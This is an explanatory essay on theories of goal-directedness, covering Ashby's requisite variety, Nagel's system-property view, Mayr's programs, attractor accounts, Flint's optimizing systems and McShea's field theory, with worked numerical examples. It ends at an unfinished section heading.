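The formula leaves out the clause that mismatched pairs must fail. The barrage therefore counts as a good regulator, and so does the rusted gun if aircraft only ever come from the north. Ashby was content to include such cases. He described a range of defences from the tortoise, whose shell reduces every blow to much the same slight disturbance, to the unarmoured fencer, who has to parry each thrust as it comes. Both keep their blood volume normal, but only the fencer's behaviour is directively correlated with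 the attack in Sommerhoff's sense, because the shell does the same thing whatever hits it.

### The law of requisite variety

Ashby introduced regulation as a game for two players. D, for disturbance, picks a row of a table. R, the regulator, sees the choice and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wins if it is *a*.

| | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
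|---|---|---|---|
| D plays 1 | *b* | *a* | *c* |
| D plays 2 | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| D plays 3 | *c* | *b* | *a* |

R can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Each answer gives *a* in only one row, so R's play satisfies Sommerhoff's strict definition with *a* as the focal condition. R could also force *b* every time, or *c*, by using a different rule. Ashby concluded that complete regulation brings complete control, meaning that a player who can hold the outcome constant against every disturbance can also choose which outcome to hold.

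Suppose now that D has more rows to choose from but R still has three columns, and that no outcome appears twice in the same column. To keep getting *a*, R must use a new column for each row. After three rows R has used them all, so the fourth row must bring in a different outcome. In general, if D has *m* choices and R has *n*, the smallest possible number of different outcomes is *m*/*n*, rounded up. Ashby called the number of distinguishable possibilities "variety". If *V* stands for the logarithm of that number, then

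*V*(outcome) ≥ *V*(disturbance) − *V*(response)

A gun has four possible aims against an aircraft with twelve possible courses. If, for each aim, every course makes the shell pass the aircraft at a different distance, the *law of requisite variety* implies that any rule for choosing the aim produces at least three different distances. No rule can therefore make the distance zero for all twelve courses. The results have to be distances, not just "hit" and "miss", because many courses would give a miss for the same aim.

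Having enough responses isn't sufficient, because they also have to depend on the disturbance. Ashby showed this with Shannon's measure of uncertainty, entropy, written *H*. Under a condition like the one on the columns, he derived

*H*(*E*) ≥ *H*(*D*) + *H*(*R* given *D*) − *H*(*R*)

where *E* is the outcome and *H*(*R* given *D*) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the disturbance. If the response is a fixed function of the disturbance, this term is zero and the variety of the responses does all it can to reduce the uncertainty of the outcome. If the gunner picks an aim by rolling a die, *H*(*R* given *D*) equals *H*(*R*), the two cancel, and the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance was. Random variety is useless here. The responses have to match the disturbances, and that is what Sommerhoff's definition requires.

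Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, objected that the law is "a limited tautology" rather than generally applicable, and that designers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook other ways to control a system. Ashby had already granted much of this, writing that the law does not depend on experiment and comparing it to the fact that four objects can form a square while three cannot. Experiment is needed to decide whether a real situation has the kind of table that the law assumes. The tortoise's table is not of that kind, since many different blows produce the same outcome without any response. Ashby's extended version of the law allows for this by subtracting a further term for the disturbances that the table itself absorbs.

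### Matching in advance

Rosenblueth and colleagues had explained constancy by the correction of errors. Directive correlation covers this, because a disturbance can reach the regulator through the error it causes. It also covers behaviour that matches the circumstances before any error occurs.

Conant and Ashby illustrated the difference with a cow. If the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is feedback, which can start only after the blood has cooled. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in the brain shows a rise in temperature with no fall beforehand. The cow's skin has detected the cold air, and its nervous system has responded to that air before it could cool the blood. Conant and Ashby thought that feedback ordinarily serves only as a reserve.

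A numerical example shows what the cow gains over a feedback system. A feedback system that halves its error at each step needs several steps to remove most of a disturbance of 5. A system that detected the cause of the disturbance could subtract 5 as the disturbance arrived, so no error would appear. Conant and Ashby called feedback "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation" because it always leaves some variation in the outcome, while regulation from the cause can in principle leave none.

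"In principle" matters here because a system that acts on causes needs to detect every kind of cause and predict how large its effect will be, whereas feedback corrects an error whatever produced it. The cow can prepare for a cold wind because nerves in its skin detect the cold, but those nerves give no warning of a fever that starts inside the animal.

The anti-aircraft predictor that Wiener and Bigelow worked on fits Sommerhoff's account better than it fits their own definition of teleological behaviour. Nobody could steer a shell after firing it, so the predictor had to match the aim to a position the aircraft had not yet reached. It relied on the aircraft's course, which determined both the aim and the later position. The predictor failed if the pilot turned while the shell was in the air, because the turn changed the aircraft's position but had no effect on the aim.

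### Who chooses the focal condition?

Whether directive correlation holds is a matter of fact once someone has specified a focal condition and a set of values. But the definition doesn't restrict which ones they specify, and with enough freedom to choose, they can find directive correlation where few people would expect it.

A closed canal connects two harbours on the same coast. The Moon's position determines the water level in both, so the levels rise and fall together. If someone opens the canal at high or low tide, no current flows, because the levels are equal. A high level in one harbour and a low level in the other would produce a current. The water in the first harbour is therefore directively correlated with the water in the second, with respect to the canal staying still when it opens. But hardly anyone would say that the tide in the first harbour has the goal of keeping the canal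 still.

Sommerhoff could reply that directive correlation is objective even though it is always relative to a focal condition, just as a town is objectively north of one place and south of another. That is a fair defence of the relation, but it doesn't define having a goal. A definition would have to explain why a hit is the gun's goal but a still canal is not the tide's. Orthogonality, a further requirement that Nagel took from Sommerhoff, limits which variables can count as matching each other but gives no rule for choosing the outcome.

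For organisms, Ashby based the focal condition on survival. Natural selection leaves creatures that keep certain "essential variables", such as body temperature, within the limits compatible with life. Even so, the theorist has to choose which states count as survival. In his example of a mouse and a cat, Ashby listed all the states that the mouse might be in afterwards, including "in four separated pieces", and said that we restrict the words "living mouse" to some of them for practicality and convenience. That choice seems harmless for the mouse, but survival does not help to choose a focal condition for the gun.

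In their main theorem, Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible, which means that the outcome varies as little as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this must give one definite response to each event in the system it regulates. If it gave two responses to the same event and these led to different outcomes, shifting probability from one response to the other could make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator would not be optimal. If both responses led to the same outcome, one of them would be superfluous. This criterion doesn't require choosing a set of good outcomes in advance, since the goal is whatever outcome the regulator holds constant. But it also counts a gun that always places its shell exactly ten metres behind the aircraft as a perfect regulator with that position as its goal, because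 the gun's outcomes have zero entropy.

Another approach is to propose a focal condition and test it against what the system does. *Final models* (2023) uses the example of someone who controls the heating in a house. The weather doesn't turn the heating on by itself, and the heating doesn't affect the weather. But if the person wants the house to be warm, neither hot nor cold, the two become dependent on each other, and the heating is on if and only if the weather is bad. Heating on a sunny day would refute this proposed goal, but not the proposal that the person only wants the house never to be cold.

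The test can therefore rule out some focal conditions, but it can leave more than one possible. A person who switches the heating off on every sunny day may be trying to avoid either a hot house or a large bill.

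## Nagel's account: a system whose parts compensate for one another

Ernest Nagel built his account of goal-directedness around cases where a disturbance and its correction come from parts of the same system, as they often do in a living body. When someone turns on the heating in cold weather, by contrast, the two come from separate sources. Nagel set out the account in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and returned to it in "Teleology Revisited", lectures he gave at Columbia University in 1977 and reprinted in 1979. He called it the system-property view because it treats goal-directedness as a property a system has because of how its parts are organised.

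### The apparatus

Tugby sets out Nagel's account in terms of a system *S* in an environment *E*, and a state *G* that *S* is in or could reach. *S* has parts *A*, *B*, *C* and so on, which causally affect whether *G* occurs. A *state variable* gives the condition of one part at one time. Its values may be numbers, such as a rate of flow, or qualities, such as "open" and "shut". The state of the whole system is the list of all these values, and *G* is a condition that only some lists satisfy.

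Suppose that *S* is in *G* with values (*x*, *y*, *z*), and then *A* changes from *x* to *x*′. Nagel called this a *primary variation* if it would take *S* out of *G* were the other variables to stay as they were:

(*x*′, *y*, *z*) does not satisfy *G*

The system compensates if the other parts then change so that, at some later time,

(*x*′, *y*′, *z*′) satisfies *G*

A system that does this, or at least moves back towards *G*, is *directively organised* with respect to *G*. It need not do so for every value of *x*′, and the values for which it succeeds make up the range of compensation. Nagel dealt with changes in the surroundings in the same way, by adding a variable for *E* to the list.

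For example, let *A*, *B* and *C* be whole numbers, and let *G* be the condition that they sum to 10. *B* and *C* can each take any value from 2 to 5. Outside events can change *A* to any value from 0 upwards, and *A* doesn't respond to *B* or *C*. At the start, *A* is 2, and *B* and *C* are both 4.

| *A* becomes | Total if *B* and *C* stay at 4 | *B* and *C* must sum to | Values of *B* and *C* that restore *G* |
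|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 5 and 5 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 4 and 5, or 5 and 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 2 and 4, 3 and 3, or 4 and 2 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 2 and 2 |
| 7 | 15 | 3 | None |

The widest possible range of compensation for *A* is therefore 0 to 6, but how much of that range is available depends on other changes to the system. With *A* at 4 and the others at 3, the system can compensate for a second change that raises *B* to 4, because *C* can fall to 2. With *A* at 6 and the others at 2, it can't compensate for even a rise of 1 in *B*, because *C* can't fall any further.

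The definition does not specify how *B* and *C* change. Suppose that each responds to the total by correcting the full difference from 10. When *A* rises to 4, the total is 12, so both fall by 2 and the total becomes 8. Both then rise by 2, and the total keeps alternating between 12 and 8. If each corrects half the difference instead, both fall to 3 and the total is 10 after one step. Only the second arrangement is directively organised towards a total of 10, although both have the same parts and respond to error.

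The condition on primary variations serves much the same purpose as Sommerhoff's clause about mismatched pairs, but it excludes fewer systems. A barrage that fills the sky hits the aircraft on any course, so a change of course is not a primary variation and the gunners have nothing to compensate for. The rat that turns right only when it can't go left failed Sommerhoff's strict clause, because turning left works in two of the three mazes. It passes Nagel's test, because a barrier on the left would keep it from the food if it kept turning left, and it responds by turning right.

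Nagel also required *G* to be "distinctive" of the system, which Tugby interprets as being part of what makes it the system it is. This partly answers the question of who chooses the outcome, since a still canal is hardly part of what makes the sea what it is. But the definition then relies heavily on the word "distinctive". The three-number system, for example, also restores the condition that the total is *even*. When *A* rises by 1, the total becomes odd, and *B* and *C* bring it back to 10. An experimenter could point out that the system never settles at 12, which is also even, so "10" describes what it does better than "even", but the formal definition doesn't include that test.

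### The water in the blood

Nagel's main example in 1977 was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* attributes this steadiness to the kidneys, which remove water, and the muscles, which supply it. Both change their rates when the blood has too much or too little water. Nagel also included the skin, and he stated the claim as a counterfactual: if more or less water had entered the blood, the kidneys, or the muscles and skin, would have adjusted their activity accordingly.

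In terms of the apparatus, *G* is a water content close to 90 per cent, and the state variables include the rates at which the organs add and remove water. The amount of water in the blood stays steady when

absorption from drink + release from muscles = removal by kidneys + other losses

In an invented example, a person's blood gains 100 millilitres of water an hour from drink and none from the muscles, and loses 60 through the kidneys and 40 through sweat and breath. On a hot day, the loss through sweat and breath rises to 70. This is a primary variation, because the blood would lose a net 30 millilitres an hour if nothing else changed. The body can compensate by cutting the loss through the kidneys to 40 and releasing 10 from the muscles, so that gains and losses are both 110. It could also cut the loss through the kidneys to 30 and release nothing from the muscles, so that both are 100.

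The system is plastic because it can reach the same water content in two ways, and persistent because it compensates for the heat. But balancing the rates only stops the loss. To replace water that the blood has already lost, the kidneys must remove water more slowly than the balancing rate for a while, or the muscles must release it faster. The system can compensate only within limits, because a person who goes without drink for long enough exhausts both remedies.

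Bedau lists sweating among the events that disturb the blood's water content, while Nagel lists the skin among the parts that correct it. They can both be right, because the skin stores water as well as losing it. Sweating drains water from the blood, but it also keeps body temperature near 37°C. An event is therefore a disturbance or a compensation only in relation to a particular *G*.

Nagel used goals to explain functions. In his view, saying that the kidneys have the function of removing water presupposes that the body is directed towards some goal *G*, such as a steady water content, and that removing water contributes to it. This would be circular if an investigator had to know the kidneys' function before finding the goal. But Tugby points out that someone can test for plasticity and persistence while knowing very little about the internal mechanism. For example, an investigator can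 give volunteers different amounts to drink, test their blood, and only then ask which organs keep the results steady.

Nagel concluded that explaining something by its goal differs from explaining it mechanically mainly in emphasis. A goal explanation identifies the end to which the parts contribute, while a mechanical one identifies the conditions that set them going. He saw no reason in this difference to give biology its own logic. As his former student Patrick Suppes recounts in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012), Nagel observed that physicists can also describe classical mechanics in terms of ends, using principles under which a system moves in whatever way minimizes or maximizes some quantity.

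### Orthogonality

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from any side, so it seems to be plastic and persistent. Nagel did not want to count it as goal-directed, so he appealed to a third requirement, orthogonality. Within certain limits, any value of one variable must be compatible with any values of the others at the same moment.

In the example of the three numbers, if *A* ranges from 0 to 6, it has seven possible values, and *B* and *C* have four each, which gives 7 × 4 × 4 = 112 combinations. Orthogonality requires all 112 to be physically possible, but only 16 of them sum to 10. If the system is nearly always in one of those 16, something about its organisation must be keeping it there, because the laws of nature would allow the other 96.

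The requirement is meant to exclude cases such as the compression of a gas. If someone slowly squeezes a fixed quantity of an ideal gas to half its volume at constant temperature, its pressure doubles, so pressure multiplied by volume stays the same. The two variables are not orthogonal, because at that temperature only one pressure is possible for each volume. The constant product is therefore not a goal of the gas, even though the rise in pressure might look like compensation for the loss of volume.

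Bedau reports that Nagel presented orthogonality as a routine condition for avoiding redundant descriptions. Someone who listed a room's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit would have two variables but only one fact about the room, so it would not be remarkable that the two always agreed.

Compensation seems to destroy the independence that Nagel requires. In a healthy person, a high intake of water and a low rate of removal by the kidneys do not go together for long, because the body prevents it. If orthogonality ruled out every regular connection between a disturbance and its correction, it would exclude the systems that Nagel meant to include. Bedau describes how Nagel, in response to criticism from Andrew Woodfield, allowed for this by requiring only that the variables be independent apart from the balance that the system itself brings about.

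Nagel illustrated this with the Watt governor of a steam engine. The governor has weighted arms that swing outwards as the engine speeds up, reducing the supply of steam. While the governor is connected, the spread of the arms depends on the engine's speed. If someone disconnects it, Nagel wrote, "any speed of the engine is compatible with any spread of the arms". The relation between speed and spread therefore depends on the governor being connected, not on natural law alone. Natural law alone does not regulate the water in the blood either. No law of physics stops the kidneys from removing water rapidly when the body is short of it, as they do in people with diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance.

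It is less clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau considers several possibilities. One possibility is that a system needs two restoring variables that are independent of each other. The blood has two, the activity of the kidneys and that of the muscles, but the governor has only one, the supply of steam, so this reading would exclude it. Nagel's remark about the governor suggests instead that the variable that goes wrong must be independent of the one that corrects it. That reading covers both of his examples, but Bedau denies that it excludes the marble.

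Nagel also wrote that no *known* law connects the engine's speed with the arms. Suppes reports that Nagel accepted this dependence on current science. A system's status could therefore change when physicists discovered a law, even if nothing in the system had changed. *The Structure of Science* gives the example that before Newton, people regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as movements towards a goal, because each was supposed to have its natural place. In 1961 Nagel left open whether the line between goal-directed systems and others always has an objective basis.

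That is more hesitant than the position Okasha finds in the later debate, where Nagel and Mayr both assume that goal-directedness is an objective property. Nagel could have kept this assumption by requiring independence under the actual laws of nature, whether or not they are known. Scientists might then be wrong about which systems have goals, as they were about smoke, but a discovery in physics would correct their mistake without causing any system to lose its goal.

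### The case against intentions

Nagel compared his view with two rivals. On the intentional view, a goal in the standard case is something an intelligent agent has in mind and consciously pursues. Nagel objected that biologists also attribute goals to organisms that can't have beliefs or intentions, to subsystems of organisms, and to inanimate systems. For example, the kidneys and muscles keep the amount of water in the blood steady even in a sleeping person who knows nothing about the process.

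Woodfield had tried to meet this objection by distinguishing a core concept of goal-directedness, which involves wanting something, from a broader one, which applies to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel was criticizing the broader concept in his remark about the tadpole. The inner state that represents the frog would presumably be some complex part of the tadpole's genetic material, and Nagel did not think this was usefully like a desire or a belief.

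Okasha thinks Nagel has a strong case about the tadpole, but that Woodfield's broader suggestion may still be defensible: biologists' talk of goals involves some projection of human traits onto other organisms. Nagel's argument assumes that the tadpole really has a goal. Someone who thinks biologists are speaking loosely when they attribute goals to tadpoles could accept everything Nagel says about genes and desires.

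Suppes asks for a stricter test of the analogy. He thinks that anyone who extends the model of human intention to other organisms should show a formal similarity to human behaviour, just as anatomists examine structures in detail when they compare the eyes of different species. He also finds explanation by beliefs and desires psychologically implausible, which would make the intentional view a poor account even of human behaviour.

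### The case against programs

Nagel also criticized Ernst Mayr, who defined goal-directed processes (he called them "teleonomic") by what controls them. Garson's *Function and Teleology* gives Mayr's 1974 definitions: a process is teleonomic if an internal program controls it, and a program is "coded or prearranged information" that leads the process towards a given end. Mayr chiefly meant DNA shaped by natural selection, but also nervous systems shaped by experience. He called a program *closed* if its instructions are fixed and *open* if learning can modify it.

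This view, too, avoids backward causation. The program that guides a salmon back to the stream where it hatched exists before the journey begins. Mayr did not think feedback was essential. He allowed that it often helps to explain how a process reaches its end despite disturbances, but held that it only makes the process more precise. He considered the mechanism that starts the process essential.

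Nagel's counterexample to Mayr's definition was the knee-jerk reflex. When a doctor taps the tendon below the kneecap, the lower leg kicks. A program controls the movement, but Nagel denied that it is goal-directed, and Suppes explains that it lacks persistence. If someone holds the leg still, the body doesn't complete the kick in another way. The example will persuade anyone who already thinks that goals require persistence, but Mayr could have replied that it only shows where the two definitions differ.

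Other objections concerned Mayr's distinctions. Nagel found the notion of an open program obscure and, according to Suppes, thought the difference between open and closed programs was clear enough in a general way but hard to apply in practice. Mayr also wanted to exclude processes that reach an end merely automatically, which he called "teleomatic". Nagel replied that applying this exclusion consistently would rule out the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to keep. This is a fault in Mayr's classification even if clocks have no goals, as Rosenblueth and colleagues had held.

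Nagel's main argument started from the fact that people judge that a salmon is making for its home stream without seeing any program in the salmon. He took such judgements to be reliable, so he concluded that they must rest on the salmon's behaviour, and he looked for a definition in terms of behaviour. Suppes agreed with him in *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited* (1980), because we attribute goals without being able to examine an internal program.

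Okasha answers that Nagel confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how people find out that it is. Given their limited powers, humans may usually detect a goal by watching a process unfold, but being goal-directed could still consist in being controlled by a program. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about atomic nuclei, but what makes something gold is that its atoms have 79 protons.

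The reply defeats Nagel's argument from evidence, but it doesn't establish Mayr's view, and Okasha allows that the view may fail for other reasons. One is that the definition still relies on the idea of an end, as Garson notices, because it describes a program as leading a process "toward a given end." If investigators must know the end before they can identify a stretch of DNA as the program for it, the program can't be what defines the end.

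Garson suggests that Mayr could treat the program as a representation that needs no mind. Mayr would then have to explain what makes DNA carry information about one outcome and not another. But most accounts of biological information rely on function, and anyone who uses one of them while following Nagel in explaining functions by goals would be arguing in a circle.

Suppes saw no inconsistency between a program view and a system-property view of the same process, since a program may be what makes the parts compensate. The disagreement is about which would be enough on its own. A governor keeps an engine's speed steady without coded instructions, unless the shape of its linkage counts as a code. If it does, the curve of a bowl might count as one too, and the marble would then be as much of a problem for Mayr's definition as for Nagel's.

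## Goals as attractors and as guidance by a surrounding field

An engine with a governor and a marble in a bowl each move towards one state from many others, whether or not they contain a program. Mathematicians call such a state an *attractor*, and the set of starting states that lead to it is the attractor's *basin*. The marble's attractor is the bottom of the bowl, and its basin is the inside of the bowl up to the rim. An attractor may also consist of many states, like the cycle that a beating heart repeats.

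Since 2012, several authors have revived the invariance account. Some define a goal as an attractor, while others ask what physically steers a system towards one.

### One equation with two attractors

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2023) identifies a goal with an attractor of a system that is far from equilibrium. Such a system, like a flame or an animal, lasts only as long as it takes in fuel or food, whereas a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature is at equilibrium and stays as it is without any supply of energy. Requiring the system to be far from equilibrium excludes the marble, but the rest of the account depends only on attractors.

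The account's main strength is its economy. Earlier theorists had relied on different signs of goal-directedness, and Heylighen lists five: equifinality (the same end from different beginnings), plasticity, persistence, negative feedback, and concerted action, in which several parts work together towards one end. He argues that the idea of an attractor explains all five. A simple equation shows how most of them follow:

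d*x*/d*t* = *x* − *x*³

The left-hand side is the rate at which a quantity *x* changes. The rate is zero if *x* is −1, 0 or 1. Between 0 and 1, *x* is larger than its cube, so *x* rises. Above 1, the cube is larger, so *x* falls. Every positive starting value therefore leads to 1, and by the same reasoning every negative one leads to −1. A system at exactly 0 stays there, but the slightest push sends it towards 1 or −1. The equation has two attractors, 1 and −1, and 0 is the border between their basins.

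Suppose that *x* has settled at 1 and something suddenly pushes it to another value.

| Push | New value of *x* | Rate of change there | Where *x* ends up | Time to come within 0.1 of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | 4 | −60 | 1 | 0.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 1 | 1.3 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 1 | 3.0 |
| −0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 5.3 |
| −1.1 | −0.1 | −0.099 | −1 | Never |

The system reaches 1 from both 0.01 and 4, which is equifinality. The width of the basin gives its plasticity, and the largest push it can recover from gives its persistence. It returns to 1 after a push of −0.9 but not after one of −1.1. Plasticity and persistence can differ greatly, since this basin has no upper limit but a downward push of more than 1 moves the system out of it. Recovery is slower when a push moves the system closer to the basin's border.

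Rewriting the equation in terms of the error, *e* = *x* − 1, brings out the negative feedback:

d*e*/d*t* = −2*e* − 3*e*² − *e*³

When the error is small, the last two terms are negligible, so the error shrinks at a rate of about twice its size. Near 0 the feedback is positive, because *x* changes at a rate of about *x*, so any small departure from 0 grows.

Rosenblueth and colleagues required feedback to involve a signal of the error, but the equation contains no such signal. An attractor guarantees only that the system's changes eventually remove a small error, which is true of a marble as well as a torpedo. Heylighen therefore derives a weaker kind of feedback than the one described in 1943.

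Concerted action needs more than one variable, as in the earlier example where *B* and *C* adjust together to restore a total of 10. Like that example, the equation involves no backward causation, because the rate of change depends only on the present value of *x*.

### How wide basins might arise

Heylighen wanted to explain both what goals are and where the first ones came from. Natural selection can refine how a system survives, but it presupposes systems that already tend to survive, according to *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, an account of the project by CLEA, his research group in Brussels.

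Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, studied goal-directedness in networks of chemical reactions. Some networks contain an *organisation*, a set of substances whose reactions with each other produce nothing outside the set and make at least as much of each substance as they use up. In CLEA's simulations, organisations formed spontaneously once a network was large and complex enough, and the attractors of the reactions corresponded to these organisations in the long run.

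Most organisations that form in this way are fragile. CLEA gives the example of a convection cell, a circular current in a liquid heated from below. A small drop in the temperature difference may destroy it, so the group does not count it as effectively goal-directed, even though it is far from equilibrium and maintains itself for a while. An organisation qualifies only if it has to act to maintain itself and succeeds despite perturbations, so the definition depends largely on persistence.

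CLEA hypothesizes that repeated disturbance may itself lead to wider basins. A push is more likely to knock a system out of a narrow basin than out of a wide one, so a system that is pushed many times should tend to end up in a wide one. The group does not yet know how wide a basin has to be.

A goal of this sort requires no foresight. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a system can return to an attractor that keeps it viable without being able to anticipate. Many goals are temporary, unlike the attractors of a fixed equation. A thirsty person, for example, stops looking for water after drinking. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, treat goals as "transient attractors" in an organism's interactions with its surroundings, and connect them as means and ends to how the organism maintains itself.

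### Recovering the shape but not the heading

An attractor needn't fix everything about a system. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (Cool, Hartl and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid of cells. Each cell holds a value between 0 and 1, and all cells follow the same rule. Some patterns of cells, called creatures, glide across the grid and keep their shape.

The researchers blanked out parts of the grid, so nearby cells had to update using only the cells still visible. They then released four kinds of creature in ten environments, each from 360 starting headings. Three of the four tended to turn away from the blanked regions, although nobody had designed them to, while the fourth usually died when it met one.

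To find out why, Cool and colleagues placed a blank square of nine cells at each point of each creature's body in turn. A creature that recovered always regained its shape, but not always its heading. The heading changed a lot only when the recovery was long and the shape was badly distorted along the way. The squares that caused these large changes were next to points where a blank square was fatal. This resembles the slow return of *x* from 0.01, which is close to the border of its basin.

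Lenia's rules treat all directions alike, so nothing restores a creature's old heading. Cool and colleagues call this partial equifinality, because creatures return to the same shape after different disturbances but end up with different headings. They suggest that keeping the shape is the creature's goal, if it has one, and that the avoidance comes from how it recovers. The creature could as easily have turned towards the blank regions. Someone who watched only the creatures' paths would probably have named avoidance as the goal.

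Heylighen's definition excludes Lenia's creatures because Lenia has no obvious counterpart to energy. Cool and colleagues consider this a reason to doubt the energy requirement, since the creatures meet many of the classic criteria.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint arrived at a similar definition from computer science in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He described both a program that solves an optimization problem and a team of people building a house as *optimizing systems*. An optimizing system tends to move from any configuration in a large set, the basin of attraction, towards a smaller set of target configurations, and keeps doing so despite perturbations.

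One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with a guess *x* and repeatedly replaces it with

*x* − 0.001 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

A guess of 1 is followed by 1.004, and later guesses rise slowly to about 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses fall back towards 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference.

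The basin excludes some first guesses, although Flint writes that any number will work. The correction is proportional to 2*x* − *x*³, which has nearly the same form as the equation above, so a guess of −1 leads to −1.414 and a guess of 0 never moves. A guess of 30 overshoots to about −78 and then to about 1,800, like the machine that chased a light in ever wider swings. These exceptions are consistent with the definition, which requires only a large basin.

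In the house example, Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day. A tree has a whole set of targets. Cutting off a branch changes its final shape, but the tree still grows to full size.

Other systems do not meet the definition. If someone moves one ball while several are bouncing around a billiard table, the balls come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite that is pushed follows a new orbit. A cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water was already inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. A molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

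Flint separates a system's *robustness*, which depends on how many kinds of perturbation it withstands and how large they can be, from its *retargetability*, which is how easily a tiny physical change can give it a different target. A barrier stops a ball rolling into a valley, but a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the robot makes the system more robust to barriers. It also makes the system retargetable, since a small change in the robot's memory could lead it to carry the ball to the highest point instead. No change that small would make the ball roll uphill by itself. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving its leaves a new shape would require altering the genes in all its cells at once.

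This distinction matters for invariance accounts because constancy alone isn't enough to draw it. Ashby's player R could hold any of three outcomes constant by adopting a different rule for each. A ball's outcome also stays constant, but the shape of the valley determines which outcome that is.

Flint treats the optimizer and what it acts on as one system. He thinks it is a mistake to ask which part of a tree is the optimizer, or whether a person's liver is one because the person couldn't earn money without it. Treating everything as one system avoids drawing a boundary between a system and its environment, but makes it harder to say whose goal the target is. Suppose one machine heats or cools a room in proportion to its distance from 18°C, and an equally strong machine does the same for 24°C. The room settles at 21°C and returns there after a draught. The whole system's target is therefore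 21°C, although neither machine is set to that temperature.

### A small thing inside a large field

An attractor describes a pattern in how a system changes, but not what physically produces it. Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, has argued since 2012 that all goal-directed systems share one physical arrangement, in which a small entity moves inside a larger structure that directs it without determining each step. He calls the larger structure a *field* and has developed the theory with Gunnar Babcock.

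McShea and Babcock (2024), in *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology*, use the example of a bacterium in a food gradient, a region where the concentration of food rises steadily in one direction. The bacterium swims straight, tumbles onto a random new heading, and swims again. It delays the next tumble if the concentration is rising. Suppose for simplicity that it can swim only up or down the gradient, and that its runs last two seconds going up and one second going down. It then spends twice as long going up as going down, so on average it climbs at a third of its swimming speed.

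The water and the bacterium's own tumbles constantly knock it off course. But the gradient is present wherever the bacterium ends up, so it starts to climb again, which makes it persistent. It is also plastic, because it can start climbing from wherever it enters the gradient.

The strongest argument for field theory is that it explains how something can keep heading for an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Babcock and McShea (2023) write in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, "The riddle in time is solved by extension in space". The field already covers everywhere the entity might stray. This explanation fits both a torpedo in a ship's sound field and a cell in a chemical gradient that spans an embryo.

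Babcock and McShea use "field" for any large physical structure that contains a smaller entity and acts on it in a consistent way. One of their examples is the mosquito population of the Alaskan Arctic, which weighs roughly 96 million pounds at its summer peak and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. A caribou herd surrounded by mosquitoes moves towards places where they are less dense, much as the bacterium moves up its gradient. The term is also relative, since a cell acts as a field for the parts inside it but belongs to the mechanism of the tissue around it.

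McShea also applies the theory to evolution. Rails on the Aldabra atoll evolved flightlessness more than once, and he regards the island's ecology as the field that directed the lineage. In *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness*, McShea (2023) adds that this view does not imply that an intention guides evolution.

### Why field theory calls goals external

Field theorists grant that the bacterium needs its internal machinery to move. But they hold that only the field directs it, and since the field is outside the entity it directs, they call goal-directedness external.

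Babcock and McShea cite as evidence an experiment on dung beetles, which roll a ball of dung away from the pile in a straight line before other beetles can steal it. Some species steer by the Milky Way. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that hid the sky, the beetles lost their way. Babcock and McShea also cite work by the biologist Michael Levin on flatworms. After cutting off a worm's head and tail, experimenters altered the electrical state of what was left, and the worm grew a head at each end. It did so again after later cuts, although its genes had not changed.

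An external field can be inside the organism. The flatworm's electrical field, for example, is inside the worm but outside the cells it directs.

The shields show that a beetle needs the sky, but not that the sky alone determines where it goes. Under the same stars, one beetle may leave the pile to the north and another to the south. Sea turtles, one of the theory's own examples, use the Earth's magnetic field to return to the beach where they hatched. If two turtles from different beaches started at the same spot, they would head for different places in the same field. Babcock and McShea call the field the turtle's only source of information about the course to its beach. That may be true of information about where the turtle is now, but something in the turtle has to determine which beach it is heading for.

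### Room to stray

The field must also leave the entity some freedom, by which field theorists mean room to wander under local influences. Babcock and McShea (2023) argue in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* that their account is consistent with physical determinism.

McShea (2016) argues in *Freedom and purpose in biology* that persistence and plasticity appear when freedom and direction are both intermediate. A speck of dust in still air has so little direction that nothing brings it back when it drifts. A passenger strapped into a train seat has so little freedom that they never leave the route and so have nothing to correct. The bacterium has enough freedom to wander, and the gradient provides enough direction to keep bringing it back to a climbing course.

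If persistence concerns what *would* happen after a perturbation, the requirement is only that a bacterium be able to stray. One that happened to swim straight to the food would still be persistent, as long as it would have recovered from a wrong turn.

### Wants as fields in the brain

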